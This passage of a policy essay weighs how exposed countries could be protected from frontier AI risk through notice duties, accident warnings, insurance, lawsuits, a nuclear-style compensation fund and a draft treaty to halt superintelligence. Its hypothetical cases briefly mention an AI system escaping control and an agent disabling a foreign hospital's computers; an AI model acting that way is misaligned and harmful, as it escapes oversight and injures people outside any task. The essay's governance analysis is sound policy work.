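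A duty to give notice could work for AI as it does under the 2001 articles. Before allowing a firm to train a far more powerful model, a government would publish an assessment of the danger to other countries and wait for their replies. The six-month wait is a problem because it is roughly as long as China's lag behind the United States, and China would be one of the countries notified. The articles let a government withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security, so it could share its safety findings and keep its methods private. But a state in a race would be tempted to call almost everything a secret. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would set such a state back less and still leave time for objections.

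Notice after an accident is easier to agree on. Governments adopted a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. An AI version could require a state to warn others within days when a system escapes or attacks foreign computers. Such a rule would have spared Australia most of its wait. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and that it now thought even partial information was better than none.

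Consultation is worth more if exposed states have a forum to speak in. According to a report by the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, only seven of the UN's 193 members have taken part in all of seven recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 in none. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue open to every member, but neither can stop a training run. Giving each country a veto would let any one of them block a technology that the rest wanted, while a right only to comment might change nothing. A right to demand an independent inspection would fall between the two. The exposed state would get information it could use against the racing state in public, and the racing state could still go ahead.

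### Insurance, lawsuits and a common fund

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risk it creates before any harm occurs. If an AI developer had to insure itself against $100 billion of damage abroad, and insurers put the yearly chance of such damage at one in a thousand, the premium would be at least $100 million a year. If better precautions cut the chance to one in ten thousand, the premium could fall to about $10 million, so the company would have a reason to spend up to $90 million a year on them. Foreign victims could also claim from the insurer if the company went bankrupt.

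Insurers have started to offer cover for losses from chatbot errors, but they have no history from which to price a loss of control over AI, and they might refuse to cover it at any affordable price. A government that required insurance would then have to stop the activity or insure it itself. If it insured the activity, taxpayers would take on a risk that foreigners had previously borne.

The risk that everyone dies would add nothing to insurance premiums, because nobody would be left to claim. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have been a catastrophe, courts should make its developer pay extra damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took. Companies would then have a reason to avoid risks that no insurer could pay out on. The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe.

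Foreigners would also need access to the courts. In 1986 an American judge sent the claims of the Bhopal victims against Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant, to India's courts. The company settled for $470 million in 1989, a small sum for thousands of deaths. A California court could likewise send away the claim of the Ghanaian hospital whose computers an American agent had disabled. A law that gave foreign victims the same right to sue as Americans would prevent this, and the 2001 articles already forbid discrimination against them.

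Courts can also consider danger before any harm has happened. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in the Peruvian Andes, feared that a glacial lake would flood his house. He asked the German power company RWE to pay under half a percent of the cost of flood protection, matching its share of historical industrial emissions. In May 2025 a court in Hamm, Germany, accepted that a company could in principle have to pay for such protection abroad. But he lost because the court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1%, which the judges thought too low. If a Ghanaian sued an AI company over a harm that had not yet happened, the judges would have no agreed probability to rely on.

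With a common fund, victims would not have to prove which company was careless. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Ha-Chi Tran looks for models in vaccine injury schemes, financial rescues, environmental treaties and nuclear power. Nuclear operators carry private insurance against accidents, and the state often covers losses above the insurers' limit.

The main nuclear liability treaties make the operator of a reactor liable even if it was not careless, and require it to carry insurance. Victims claim from the operator alone, so they need not work out which supplier was at fault. Foreign victims have the same rights as local ones, but they must normally sue in the country where the accident happened. Most of the treaties also let states cap the operator's liability. A 1997 convention adds an international fund, which member states pay into mainly according to their nuclear capacity and partly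 according to their UN dues. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country of the accident.

Tran doesn't recommend a particular design for AI, so the example below uses the nuclear formula. States would pay nine-tenths of a $100 billion fund in proportion to their AI computing power and one-tenth in proportion to their UN dues. The shares of computing power are Epoch AI's estimates for May 2025.

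| Contributor | Share of AI computing power | Share of UN dues | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 22% | $69.7 billion |
| China | 15% | 20% | $15.5 billion |
| All other states | 10% | 58% | $14.8 billion |

Under this formula, a country with no data centres would pay almost nothing and could still claim. But if a careful state paid as much as a reckless one, the fund would not make anyone safer. Discounts for countries that accept inspections could correct this.

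The nuclear record suggests that the fund would be too small. The 1997 convention would provide at most a few hundred million dollars, but the operator of the Fukushima reactors has paid victims of the 2011 accident about $70 billion, with loans from the Japanese state. The treaties also bind only the states that join them, and the Soviet Union belonged to none when Chernobyl exploded. Even a $100 billion fund would cover only 1% of what a racing state would owe for a million deaths.

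More basically, Tran questions why the public should underwrite private companies whose products, unlike vaccines, may not be public goods. A partial answer is that foreigners already do so whenever they are not compensated for the damage these companies cause them. Tran also expects rivalry between the great powers to obstruct any global scheme, and that objection is harder to answer.

### Who should carry more of the burden?

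Any of these schemes would raise the question India raised in Paris about how far duties should differ between countries. Proposals to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI are usually brief, and many are mainly about access to the technology.

In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), experts led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complain that poorer countries carry heavy compliance costs but have little influence over the rules. They want each country's duties to depend on its level of development, technological capacity and existing governance. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and controlling the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them.

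That list of criteria omits past contribution to the danger, which was central to India's case. The omission makes little difference today, because the countries with the greatest technological capacity have also done most to create the danger. It would matter if a country raced, caused harm and then fell behind. The climate talks have treated China as a developing country even though it is the largest emitter. If China had the same status for AI, it could ask for lighter duties despite being the second most advanced AI power. The World Internet Conference's experts make such a request harder by assigning the main duty to leading developers, several of which are Chinese.

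Lighter duties for poor countries are riskier for AI than for carbon. If Malawi burns more coal, the world warms very slightly. If a poor country with loose rules hosts one dangerous training run, the consequences could be global, and the World Internet Conference's experts warn that a regulatory gap in one country could become a danger to all. It would be safer to apply the same safety rules everywhere and have rich countries pay more of the cost. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, worked partly in this way. Developing countries had to give up the same chemicals as rich ones, but they had about ten more years to do so, and rich countries paid much of the cost. For AI, rich countries might pay for inspectors in Nairobi or secure computers in Accra, but a ten-year delay would defeat the purpose of common rules.

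### Treaties to halt superintelligence

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty to that end. The institute is an American group that considers extinction likely if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

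Under their treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Training runs above a hundredth of that amount would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some models had already exceeded the limit by 2025, but people could go on using today's models. To enforce the limit, governments would track the specialised chips needed for advanced AI, and anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, because better methods could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one.

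The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would deprive the world of useful AI and the United States of its lead, that inspectors might leak secrets, and that governments do not currently want such a treaty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So they would want nearly every country to join, with security and access to computers as rewards and economic sanctions if necessary.

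This treaty would both help and hurt exposed countries. It would reduce the danger at its source, which neither insurance nor a fund can guarantee. But the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and other states would join mainly if they had power or some hold over AI development. Ghana would not qualify, yet it could face sanctions for refusing a halt designed by the two countries most responsible for the danger. Its citizens would also have no say in losing whatever future AI might have brought them, such as new medicines.

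A modest correction would be to let countries without frontier developers elect a few council members. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and it still could with these members. The elected members could see the inspection reports and press for a share of the benefits of permitted AI, to which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone has a claim in any case.
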